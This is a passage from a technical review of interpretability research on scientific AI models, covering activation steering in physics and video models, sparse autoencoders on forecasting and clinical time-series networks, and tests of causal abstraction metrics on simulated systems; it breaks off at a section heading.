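Fear and colleagues also applied the shear-flow directions to other systems. Because the grids differ, they averaged Δ over all positions and added the same list of numbers everywhere. In fluid heated from below, adding the vortex direction strengthened convection, and subtracting it weakened convection. In a simulation of colliding gases, adding the vortex direction produced rotating structures, mostly along shock fronts, where vortices would be expected. Adding the speed direction made the shock fronts move faster. In a chemical reaction with no flowing fluid, adding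 the vortex direction turned small travelling spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation that applies across systems.

They leave open how Walrus produces a vortex where none should occur. It might introduce a physically possible disturbance and then simulate its growth correctly, or it might follow altered but consistent laws. The push might also only make the output look more like a vortex. Two findings favour real physics. Pressure and velocity change together with the visible pattern, and flows already close to forming vortices need only a small push. Flows far from that point need a large push, which badly distorts the pressure and velocity.

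Some results suggest that part of the effect comes from a template of where vortices usually appear, which the full Δ can include because it has separate values for each position. Subtracting the full Δ from a laminar flow inverted the pressure pattern, although less rotation should flatten it. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting the full Δ both increased convection. The averaged Δ contains no such template and gave more sensible results, but in shear flow it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even at a higher steering strength.

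Fear and colleagues judged the results from images and report no pushes along random directions. The chemical result especially needs that comparison, because the same reaction forms spots or spirals depending on its settings, and other disturbances might also tip it from one pattern to the other. Measurements could also help to settle the question of validity. In an incompressible fluid, as much must flow into every small region as flows out of it, so the velocities u and v along the two axes must satisfy

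∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

A researcher could check whether steered flows violate this rule more than ordinary Walrus predictions do. Another test would be to stop steering once a vortex has formed, then continue from that state in both Walrus and a conventional solver. A physically valid vortex should develop in much the same way in both.

### Motion direction in video encoders

A video model receives only pixels, so it has to infer motion. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied encoders, networks that turn a video into activations for other programs to use. Their main example was V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own activations for hidden parts of a video. They made 392 short clips of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, and probed every layer. Speed and acceleration were readable from the first layers.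 Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes.

Direction becomes readable late, which fits a textbook order of motion processing, but acceleration does not follow that order. A person would calculate acceleration from changes in velocity, whereas in the network it was readable at least as early as velocity. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not compute each variable from the one before it, as a physics simulator would.

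To count the dimensions that encode direction, they trained a probe, removed the part of the activations that it used, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until the probes failed. Each probe predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, which avoids the jump from 360° to 0°. At the depth where direction emerges, about 40 to 50 features encoded it.

They then tried to steer the model to represent the ball as rolling at 90° in every video. They computed the steering directions from 240 clips and trained a separate probe on the other 103 to read the result. Without steering, this probe's readings were on average 82.9° from the target. Steering along the directions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50°, but using about 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. The readings also moved away from the true directions as they approached the target, so steering replaced the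 original signal instead of adding a second one.

Joseph and colleagues contrast this with Walrus and with language models, where a single direction can be enough. However, the methods differ, and the number of successful probes can exceed the number of directions in which a concept moves the activations. Suppose twenty activations each equal a ball's velocity to the right plus separate noise, and some are much less noisy than others. The first probe relies mainly on the cleanest activation. Once that activation is removed, the next probe can rely on the second cleanest, and so on. But when the velocity changes, all twenty activations move together along one line, which a difference of means would find. Representing a full circle of directions of motion takes at least two dimensions, and the correct push depends on where the ball was heading before. Joseph and colleagues found that steering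 within a two-dimensional circle formed by direction-sensitive units had little effect, so the choice of probes may not fully explain the difference.

They also compared the dimensions used for direction with those used to judge whether an event is possible. The overlap was 7% to 13%, about what two random sets of the same sizes would have. They conclude that the network does not reuse direction when it judges plausibility. That conclusion is too strong, because the result of a calculation can be stored in different activations from its inputs. For example, a network that monitors a machine might compute overheating from temperature and still store the two separately. There is also some evidence of a link between direction and plausibility. When the researchers blocked attention between nearby parts of the video at the critical depth, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy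 on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while accuracy at classifying photographs barely changed. The two abilities therefore depend on some of the same processing, whether or not one uses the other's result.

### A probe that grades its own push

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to steer the judgement of plausibility itself in a smaller encoder, VideoMAE. A classifier trained on layer 5 activations distinguished possible from impossible events with 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Alam used the classifier's weights as a concept activation vector. With a steering coefficient of α = 5, the classifier labelled every test video impossible, and with α = −5 it labelled all of them possible.

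These figures follow almost entirely from the arithmetic. If the push happens at layer 5 and the same layer's probe reads the result, the score becomes

w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖

because v is w scaled to length 1. A large enough α therefore changes every verdict, whatever the network has learned. A random direction would work too if it were pushed harder. The one that Alam used for comparing angles was 85° from the concept vector, and a push along it would need to be only about 11 times as strong.

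Alam also reports that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concludes that the physics representation is localised at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, so changes in later layers cannot affect it. The pushes at layers 0 to 4 are more informative because they changed the reading at layer 5, so their effect persisted through the processing in between. This does not show that any later part of VideoMAE uses the signal. Measuring the effect of the pushes on a probe trained separately on the final layer, or on a task that depends on the encoder's output, could provide that evidence.

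Joseph and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by reading the result with a held-out probe. But they tested only the activations, so their test shows that they changed the network's general representation of direction but doesn't show whether later layers respond to the change.

### Changing the generated video

Video generators allow a more direct test because their output is itself a video. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) examined three video diffusion models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. These models start from noise and remove it step by step to produce a video. They divide the video into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames.

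For the probes, Kneifl and colleagues simulated 200 videos of each of three scenes: a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball thrown through the air under varying gravity. They added noise to the videos and recorded the activations as the models removed it. With equal amounts of signal and noise, probes on the tokens around the ball recovered the strength of gravity as follows:

| | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
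|---|---|---|---|
| R² from activations near the ball | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| R² from the model's input near the ball | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| R² from activations across the whole picture | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored slightly below zero, as expected. For the rolling and thrown balls, tokens on the opposite side of the picture were less informative than those around the ball. The signal is therefore concentrated around the ball, even though gravity can be worked out only by comparing several moments.

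The models make the gravity in each video easy to read with a linear probe. Kneifl and colleagues say that the models add information that the input lacks, but this is strictly impossible, because the simulator chose each video's gravity at random and a model can learn that value only from its input. Probing untrained copies of the models would show how much easier training makes the value to read.

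The choice of scenes also affects what a probe's label means. Kneifl and colleagues gave all balls the same density so that mass could be inferred from size. Probes recovered mass with an R² of at least 0.90 for the rolling ball, but mass in these videos was proportional to the cube of the radius. The result therefore does not show that the models would treat a hollow ball differently from a solid one.

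To test whether the probes depended on the scene, the researchers changed the floor, the camera angle, the object's shape or the number of balls. Applied unchanged, the probes had a median R² of only 0.16, but the median correlation between their predictions and the true values was still about 0.90. The predictions mostly had the wrong scale and zero point. After the researchers corrected both using ten videos from the new scene, the median R² rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. This suggests that in Wan and CogVideoX, the direction that encodes a quantity is fairly stable across scenes, although its scale and zero point change.

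For steering, Kneifl and colleagues chose the simplest case, a ball that rolls left or right. They first found 52 random starting points from which each model generated a ball rolling left. They then generated the videos again from the same starting points, pushing the activations towards "right" during the first quarter of the steps. An object tracker measured which way the ball went. The flip ratio is the share of videos in which it now rolled right:

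| | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "right" | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Text prompt asking for "right" | 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| Push towards "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the strongest evidence in the video studies that a direction found by a probe can control what a model does, because success was measured by the ball's movement rather than by another probe. Steering along this direction also worked better than prompting the model in words.

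The row of zeros makes the control look stronger than it is. After the push towards "left", the tracker classified only 77% of Wan's videos, 50% of CogVideoX's and 33% of Open-Sora's as rolling left. In the rest, the movement was ambiguous or vertical, or the tracker could not follow the ball reliably. The push therefore disrupts many videos even when the ball was already rolling in that direction. Disruption might also explain some of the flips to the right, and pushes along random directions would show how many.

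Steering also required a separate vector for every token. A single vector averaged over the picture either did nothing or ruined the video, probably because the ball occupies only a few tokens and the average retains little of their signal. For speed, gravity and the other quantities, Kneifl and colleagues had good probes only for averaged activations, and could not steer with them. With only 200 videos per scene, they had too little data to find good directions for every token, so this failure does not mean that the models ignore gravity.

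### Controlling a model and explaining it

If pushing a model's activations along a direction reliably changes the output in the expected way, and random pushes of the same size do not, the later layers must respond to that direction. This is enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it does not prove that the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes.

A swap comes closer to testing normal use. Suppose v, scaled to length 1, is meant to carry speed in a traffic forecaster. Take the activations for a slow car and a fast car, and give the slow car the fast car's value along v, leaving everything else unchanged:

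h_slow → h_slow + (v·h_fast − v·h_slow)·v

If the model carries speed along v alone, the forecast for the slow car should now have the fast car's speed, and its route should change only where the higher speed requires it. The forecast can therefore be checked against a specific speed, whereas an ordinary push predicts only that the forecast will speed up. The value along v also stays within the range that real traffic produces, although its combination with the slow car's other activations may still be unusual. Formal causal tests extend this idea to several variables at once.

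If the swap moved the slow car's forecast only halfway to the faster speed, the rest of the information might lie in other directions or layers. Even a complete shift would not show that the direction represents speed rather than weight if the faster road users in all the available recordings were also the heavier ones.

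## Sparse autoencoders on time-series models

Probing and steering can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and they try to name the features afterwards. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluations on language models and argues that the method is most useful when nobody knows the relevant concepts in advance. For known concepts, simpler methods often do better. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the activations. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for a concept an engineer can already define, such as overheating, but a sparse autoencoder might help find out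 what else a forecasting model tracks.

### From activations to named features

The common TopK version consists of two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and z contains one value per feature. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The list of features, called a dictionary, is usually much longer than x, so many patterns can each have their own feature, as long as only a few occur at once.

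Suppose x = (3, 1), k = 1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, the features' values are 3, 1 and 2.8. TopK keeps only the first, so x̂ = (3, 0). If a researcher then ablates the first feature by setting it to zero, the result is (0, 0). This differs from the reconstruction only in the first activation, but it differs from the original activations in both, because the reconstruction had already lost the second.

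Training does not assign meanings to a sparse autoencoder's features. To name them, researchers can run the time-series model on artificial series with known properties, such as a trend, seasonality, a sudden shift in level or high volatility. They then name each feature after the property that correlates best with its activity, or leave it unnamed if no correlation reaches a threshold. These names can be misleading. An upward trend and an upward level shift both raise the later values of a series, so a feature that responds only to high values could receive either name.

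### Labels and ablations in Chronos

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied this procedure to Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter transformer that forecasts many kinds of time series. Its encoder processes the past values and its decoder generates the forecast. Mishra trained TopK autoencoders at six places: three encoder layers, two decoder layers, and the point where the decoder takes in information from the encoder. Each autoencoder represented 1,024 activations with 8,192 features, at most 64 of them active at once. Of the 49,152 features, 17.2% received a name. The share was 3.1% to 5.5% in the decoder and much higher in parts of the encoder.

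Mishra tested whether the forecasts depend on the features by ablating them, putting the altered reconstruction back into the model and measuring the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). CRPS measures the error between the predicted distribution and the value that occurred, so lower is better. The test data came from ETT, a standard forecasting benchmark of measurements from electricity transformers.

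| Encoder layer | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a name | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Features in use | 4.8% | 23.3% | 54.0% |
| Most common name | High frequency | Upward level shift | Seasonality |
| Median rise in error from ablating one feature | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.98 |
| Largest rise in error from ablating one feature | 26.32 | 38.61 | 11.65 |
| Error at the start of cumulative ablation | 7.05 | 2.61 | 3.62 |
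| Error after ablating 64 features | 21.54 | 25.32 | 2.73 |

Mishra concludes that the middle layer detects abrupt changes and is critical to the forecast, while the final layer holds a richer but less important set of concepts. However, the final layer may have more named features mainly because it uses more features. In the first two rows, the share of features with a name is close to the share in use in every encoder layer, so nearly any feature that responds at all may match one of the ten available names.

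### A missing baseline

Mishra ran 392 single-feature ablations: 64 in each of the three encoder layers and another 200 in a larger run on the final layer. Every ablation raised the error. According to Mishra, this shows that the model uses each tested feature.

That conclusion depends on the comparison. Mishra subtracts the error of the original model from the error after ablation, and does not report the error of a model that runs on the complete reconstruction. If C stands for the forecast error, the measured effect of feature j has two parts:

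C(x̂ without j) − C(x) = [C(x̂ without j) − C(x̂)] + [C(x̂) − C(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the feature. The second is the increase in error from replacing the activations with an imperfect copy, and it is the same for every feature in a layer. If this increase is large enough, all the measured effects will be positive, even for features the model doesn't use.

The larger run on the final layer suggests that this happened. The 200 effects had a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the largest was 2.44. The effects would look like this if the reconstruction itself raised the error by about 2.4 and no single feature mattered much. Ablating all 200 features together also left the error almost unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. If removing each feature really raised the error by about 2.37, removing all of them should raise it too. A direct check would be to "ablate"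 a feature that is already zero, since any rise in error would then come from the reconstruction.

The evidence for the middle layer is stronger. Reconstruction adds the same amount of error at every point of a cumulative ablation, so it cannot explain the rise in error from 2.61 to 25.32. At least some of the 64 features must matter in the middle layer, and the same is true of the early layer.

The importance of any single feature is less certain. In the middle layer, ablating one feature raised the error by 38.61, more than ablating 64 features did, even though Mishra apparently took both sets from the same ranking. Features may have offset one another, but the measurements may also be unreliable. On the final layer, the standard deviation of the effects was 2.07 in the smaller run, about seventy times that in the larger run. The larger run used four times as many stretches of data and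 twice as many sampled forecasts for each, which should reduce random error only by a factor of about three. Something else must have differed between the runs, and Mishra tested the middle layer only with the smaller set-up.

The improvement in the final layer, from 3.62 to 2.73, was also measured in the smaller set-up. Mishra suggests that the ablated features help with other kinds of data but hurt performance on ETT. However, the larger run showed no real improvement, so chance is another possible explanation.

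None of these ablations tests whether the features' names are accurate. Mishra chose the features by the size of their decoder weights, and 64 features are less than 1% of the dictionary. The results therefore don't show that the final layer's 1,439 seasonality features are unimportant, or that Chronos relies on the middle layer's 1,024 features for upward level shifts. A better test would ablate only the level-shift features, then check whether forecasts get worse mainly for series that contain level shifts.

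### A sparse autoencoder designed for forecasters

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, avoid the baseline problem by comparing two reconstructed states. If ĥ is the reconstruction of a hidden state h, f is the rest of the forecasting model, y is the true future and ℓ measures the forecast error, the effect of feature i is

FIS_i = average of [ℓ(f(ĥ without i), y) − ℓ(f(ĥ), y)]

A feature that is already zero now has exactly zero effect. As a further control, Liu and Xie subtract the feature's contribution directly from the original h, which avoids the reconstruction error.

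They developed their autoencoder, TSAE, mainly on PatchTST, a forecaster that cuts the history of each measured variable into short overlapping patches. TSAE reconstructs the hidden state of a patch from two dictionaries, one that all variables share and a smaller one that belongs to the patch's own variable c:

ĥ = D_shared·z_shared + D_c·z_private + b

A steep rise can then have the same feature wherever it occurs, while a peculiarity of one sensor can have a private feature. Each feature also has a gate, which decides whether the feature is active, and a separate magnitude:

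z = 1[g(h) > 0]·m(h)

The first factor is 1 if the gate is open and 0 otherwise. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low applies only to the gate. In many other sparse autoencoders, this penalty also shrinks the magnitudes, which could distort a feature meant to track the steepness of a slope.

Finally, a training penalty discourages features from flickering between neighbouring patches:

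L_temp = average of w·‖z_next − z_now‖₁, with w = exp(−d²/2)

Here d measures how much the raw data in the two patches differ. The weight w is 1 for identical patches and 0.14 for d = 2, so the penalty for abrupt changes in features is small when the data also change abruptly. After the main training, Liu and Xie briefly adjust TSAE so that forecasts from ĥ match those from h.

Their evaluation protocol, TSEVAL, examines six aspects separately:

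- Fidelity: how closely the reconstruction matches the hidden state.
- Coherence: whether a feature is active in consistent variables and situations.
- Calibration: whether its strength follows a measurable property of the raw data, such as slope or volatility.
- Forecast sensitivity: how much the forecast error changes when the feature is ablated.
- Hidden-state control: whether subtracting the feature from the original state has a similar effect.
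- Input baselines: whether the features add anything to methods that only rank the importance of inputs.

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four other sparse autoencoders on three ETT data sets and a weather data set, training each with three random seeds. All had roughly the same number of active features. TSAE had the lowest reconstruction error on all four data sets, but it never had the best calibration or the best physical correlation, which compares a feature's activity with the best match among eight properties of the raw data.

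| | Reconstruction error × 1,000: TSAE / best other | Physical correlation: TSAE / best other | Calibration error: TSAE / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.44 / 13.59 | 0.541 / 0.653 | 0.624 / 0.567 |
| ETTh2 | 6.04 / 7.99 | 0.571 / 0.752 | 0.595 / 0.520 |
| ETTm1 | 10.35 / 11.44 | 0.571 / 0.598 | 0.673 / 0.608 |
| Weather | 1.70 / 1.85 | 0.310 / 0.321 | 0.768 / 0.725 |

On ETTh2, the JumpReLU autoencoder, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, had the worst reconstruction error of the five (10.86) but the best physical correlation and calibration. Some of the other differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Still, choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error alone would not have reliably identified the one whose features best follow slope or volatility.

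TSAE led in fidelity, with forecasts 4% to 26% closer to the original ones than those of the next best autoencoder. But only TSAE received the extra training for this purpose, and its private dictionaries gave it more features in total. A gated autoencoder without TSAE's other additions did better than TSAE on both reconstruction and forecasts when tested on another forecaster, DLinear.

Liu and Xie's case study of individual features gives better evidence than the Chronos ablations that a named feature matters. Two shared features had correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 with the steepness of the slope. Liu and Xie ablated features like these, and also control features that were active about as often but followed the physical properties less closely. Ablating the shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as ablating their controls. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on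 ETTh1 but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two ETT data sets. However, the researchers chose the features for their high correlations and did not match the controls on how strongly they were active. A feature with larger values could have a greater effect on the forecast just because ablating it removes more of the hidden state.

### Clinical records and black-box models

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built more of the human form of a concept into the features themselves. They studied networks that predict outcomes such as death from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, which contain up to 135 variables. Each of their 1,280 features combines at most three variables in the reconstruction and is active within up to four "islands", bell-shaped windows in time:

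g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)²/(2σ²))

The centre μ and width σ can differ between patients. After training the dictionary, Yeo and colleagues train a selector to find the islands that matter for each prediction. A language model then names the features based on example patients.

The researchers tested faithfulness by altering the measurements that an explanation ranked as most important and recording how much the prediction changed. Their method scored highest on four of the five networks. On one of these, it scored 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the best alternative. On the fifth network, STraTS, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.071 for the best alternative. They also ablated features in order of importance. Removing the top 26 shifted the predicted probability of death by 0.170, compared with 0.099 for 26 random features. They plotted the shift from reconstruction alone as a baseline.

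Four clinicians gave 30 of the feature names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, although they often disagreed about individual names. Some names were too specific, such as one that specified cardiogenic shock when the feature's variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The time windows made the features easier to read but had little effect on the faithfulness score, so the properties that help clinicians recognise a concept do not necessarily make the explanation accurate.

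Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, don't use the model's activations at all. Their autoencoder encodes the input series as a few concepts and decodes these into a new series x̃. Training requires x̃ to resemble the input and to produce nearly the same prediction from the black-box model f. To measure faithfulness, they remove the relevant concepts, decode the rest into x̃⁻ and compute

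F = ‖f(x) − f(x̃⁻)‖²

For PatchTST on ETTh1, TimeSAE scored 2.12 and the next best method 1.90. It had the highest score in three of the five comparisons.

This score also uses the original input as its baseline, so a poor reconstruction could raise it. Poor reconstruction is probably not the main reason for the high scores, because when Oublal and colleagues removed the training term that keeps the two predictions close, the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31. Extra reconstruction error should have raised it. A more basic limitation is that the concepts belong to a second model of the data, so a concept that matches a daily cycle does not show that the black-box model contains a variable for that cycle.

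### Different runs, different dictionaries

Even a well-tested feature may be missing from the next dictionary someone trains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language-model activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of the directions was at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46°). By this fairly generous standard, two dictionaries of 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

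The overlap between runs shrank when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more features to be active at once. TopK autoencoders, which Mishra used on Chronos, were less stable than an older type that penalises the size of the features' values. Many features with no match in the other run still had convincing descriptions, so a convincing description does not show that a second run would find the same feature.

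Dictionary size also affects which features appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain both new features and features similar to those in smaller ones, and that a second autoencoder can split features into more specific parts. It describes the choice of size as subjective. A larger dictionary trained on the same Chronos model might therefore contain a different number of level-shift features.

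Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of a run reappeared in the others. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With much longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Ablating stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than ablating four times as many unstable ones.

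The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, the same motion can be described by position and velocity or by their sum and difference. In an artificial data set, 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

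Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the resulting features were stable, but their automatically generated descriptions could still score well. The same control would be useful for Chronos, since names based on correlation might also fit features of an untrained forecaster.

Archetypal autoencoders, one of several proposed remedies, build their features from representative data points, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their reported stability to similar starting points and the way stability was measured. Two runs that start with nearly the same dictionary will look alike even if training does nothing to bring them together. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that made independently trained dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B more similar.

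Much less is known about time-series models. Mishra reports no comparison between seeds. Liu and Xie trained with three seeds but measured only the variation in average scores and did not match individual features. Yeo and colleagues matched features between three runs on one clinical network. In 77% of the matched pairs, the features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. This comparison overstates the agreement, because Yeo and colleagues had matched the features by their variables. A more independent measure is whether matched features are active in the same patients. The correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for random pairs, so a feature with nearly the same variables may respond to rather different patients after retraining.

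Yeo and colleagues also compared dictionaries from different networks trained on the same records. Between 78% and 88% of matched feature pairs shared at least two main variables, but the correlation of their activity across patients was only 0.11 to 0.25. They conclude that the groups of variables come largely from the data, while the network affects when the features are active and how much they matter. A clinician who recognises such a group therefore learns something about the patients, but not necessarily how a particular network makes its predictions.

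## Alignment measures tried on systems with known explanations

Measures of alignment are hard to check on trained models because nobody has an independent record of which variables the network uses. If a probe reads speed from a traffic forecaster, or an ablation damages a forecast, researchers have no known answer to compare the result with. The mean correlation coefficient compares latents with true variables, but it doesn't test whether changing a latent has the right consequences. Researchers can instead try the measures on systems they already understand, pairing each system with a correct explanation and with deliberately broken ones. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this for ten simulated systems and more than thirty measures in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

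They describe all ten systems in terms of causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a high-level description match corresponding interventions on the detailed system. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers have applied the idea to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks.

### From individual animals to population equations

One of the ten systems is a simulation of predators and prey that tracks every animal. Its high-level explanation is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which contain only the number of prey N and the number of predators P:

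dN/dt = αN − βNP
dP/dt = δNP − γP

Checking whether the equations are a valid abstraction of the simulation takes four steps:

1. Map the variables. Each detailed variable belongs to one high-level variable or to a group of unmapped variables that the explanation omits. Each prey animal belongs to N and each predator to P.
2. Map the values. A function τ turns the detailed state into high-level values, here by counting. Many different herds have the same N.
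3. Match the interventions. Setting N to 200 in the equations corresponds to any change in the simulation that leaves exactly 200 prey.
4. Compare the results. Run the equations after the high-level intervention ν, run the simulation after a matching detailed intervention μ, and translate the simulation's result with τ.

The explanation E is a valid abstraction of the detailed system M if the two results agree for every matched pair:

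E(do ν) = τ(M(do μ))

This is the commuting condition: translating an intervention and then running the equations gives the same answer as running the simulation and then translating.

Suppose α = 0.1, β = 0.002, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, and there are 20 predators. If someone sets the number of prey to 200, one time step of the equations gives 212 prey and 23 predators. The simulation has to give the same totals whichever 200 animals it contains. It can do so if all the animals mix freely. But if they live on a grid and predators eat only nearby prey, the result depends on where the animals are. With all the prey in one corner and all the predators in the opposite one, no prey is eaten at first, and the totals are 220 and 19. The equations have only one answer for N = 200, so they can't be right for both arrangements. Méloux and colleagues use a version on a 20 × 20 grid as one of their broken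 explanations. (Their simulator reports the totals itself, so τ has nothing left to count.)

Omitting a variable is also a causal claim. For example, the equations have no variable for grass, so they are a complete explanation only if changing the amount of grass affects neither population. The standard definition of causal abstraction allows unmapped variables, but most measures of it don't test the researcher's choice of variables.

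### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues turn the commuting condition into a score, the Causal Abstraction Error or CAE:

CAE = average over matched pairs (ν, μ) of D[E(do ν), τ(M(do μ))]

D measures how much the two results disagree, for instance as a squared difference. The interventions are random and may change several variables at once. A top-down version draws a high-level intervention and then picks a detailed one that matches it, while a bottom-up version starts from the detailed system. Some draws also overwrite the omitted variables with random values. The explanation doesn't include these variables, so it predicts no effect, and any effect on the outcome raises the error.

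Besides the predator-prey system, the benchmark contains a gas, two models of heat flow, a magnet, a gene network, two electronic circuits, a 1970s processor and a small transformer. One of the heat models follows 1,000 randomly moving particles, and the map τ converts their positions into densities in 50 bins. For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote down a correct high-level model and then broke the model, the map or the conditions under which the model holds. For example, they set the rate of heat diffusion to zero or let prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, and wanted valid explanations to score at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15.

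The causal abstraction measures separated the two groups best and worked on every system. The more familiar measures had several kinds of trouble:

- Prediction error cannot detect a wrong mechanism that produces the right outputs.
- Representational similarity compares which states each model treats as alike. Like the other measures of representation, it did not consistently detect faults that appear only under intervention.
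- Probing accuracy is perfect by construction for directly measured continuous variables, such as the population totals.
- Equation residuals measure how far the observed changes deviate from those the equations predict. They apply only to systems that change over time, and they cannot reveal the effect of something that never varied in the data.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a causal measure that researchers often use on neural networks. Each test copies the part of the network's state that should carry a high-level variable from one run into another, as in the earlier example where a slow car received a fast car's value along a supposed speed direction. IIA is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's output for the same swap. Unlike CAE, IIA checks only the final output.

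CAE can also show how an explanation gradually fails. In a thin gas, it was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction. As density rose, the ideal gas law's error grew first, and eventually both errors approached 1. Méloux and colleagues call the van der Waals equation marginally more faithful in the thin gas, but it had the higher error in two of the three set-ups they tested, with only ten samples each.

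### Six hidden faults

Méloux and colleagues also designed six small experiments in which the fault is invisible in ordinary data or appears only under particular interventions. None of the measures based on prediction, input sensitivity or representation detected the faults consistently. The causal measures did as follows:

| Fault | IIA | CAE without omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
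| A hidden resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A hidden backup path affects the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value, and a later step compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation adds a causal link that does not exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation is wrong about states that never occur naturally | Detected | Detected | Detected |
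| The explanation lacks a causal link that does exist | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The backup path uses XOR, an operation that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. According to the explanation, an input x sets m, and m alone sets the output y. In the detailed system, y is 1 if m is 1 or if a XOR b is 1, where a and b are omitted variables:

| m | a | b | a XOR b | Actual y | Explained y |
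|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as a and b are equal, the explanation predicts y perfectly under every intervention on x or m. It fails only when m is 0 and a differs from b, so a measure that never changes a and b separately cannot detect the fault.

Whether such a fault matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the experiment with the hidden resource, the equations are right as long as the resource stays at its usual level. An ecologist may accept them for extrapolating from a stable period, but should not use them to predict the effects of a drought.

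Whether the third fault is really a fault also depends on how strictly one reads the explanation. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, whereas the explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 gives z = 13 in both, so a swap doesn't expose the difference. Setting m directly to 6 does, giving z = 9 in the system and z = 7 in the explanation. However, the explanation's m is 1.5 times the system's, so the explanation would be valid if τ multiplied m by 1.5. CAE rejects it because Méloux and colleagues fixed the map in advance. Rejecting it is right if m has to be a temperature in degrees, but too strict if any scale will do.

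IIA's failure to detect the last fault is harder to account for. In this case, the system computes y from m, while the explanation computes y directly from x. Swapping m between two runs should change y in the system but not in the explanation, so IIA, as defined, should detect the difference. The miss may come from how Méloux and colleagues implemented the swap, so it is weaker evidence against the measure than the other three misses.

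Almost all the evidence for testing omitted variables comes from the first two experiments, which Méloux and colleagues designed to require the test. At most two of the ten main systems had omitted variables to test, and the paper's appendices are inconsistent about one of them, the logic circuit. In the others, every variable was either mapped or exempt from the test. In the experiment with unreachable states, the test also made the broken explanation harder to distinguish from the valid one, because random changes to omitted variables sometimes raised the valid explanation's error.

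### How many interventions a test needs

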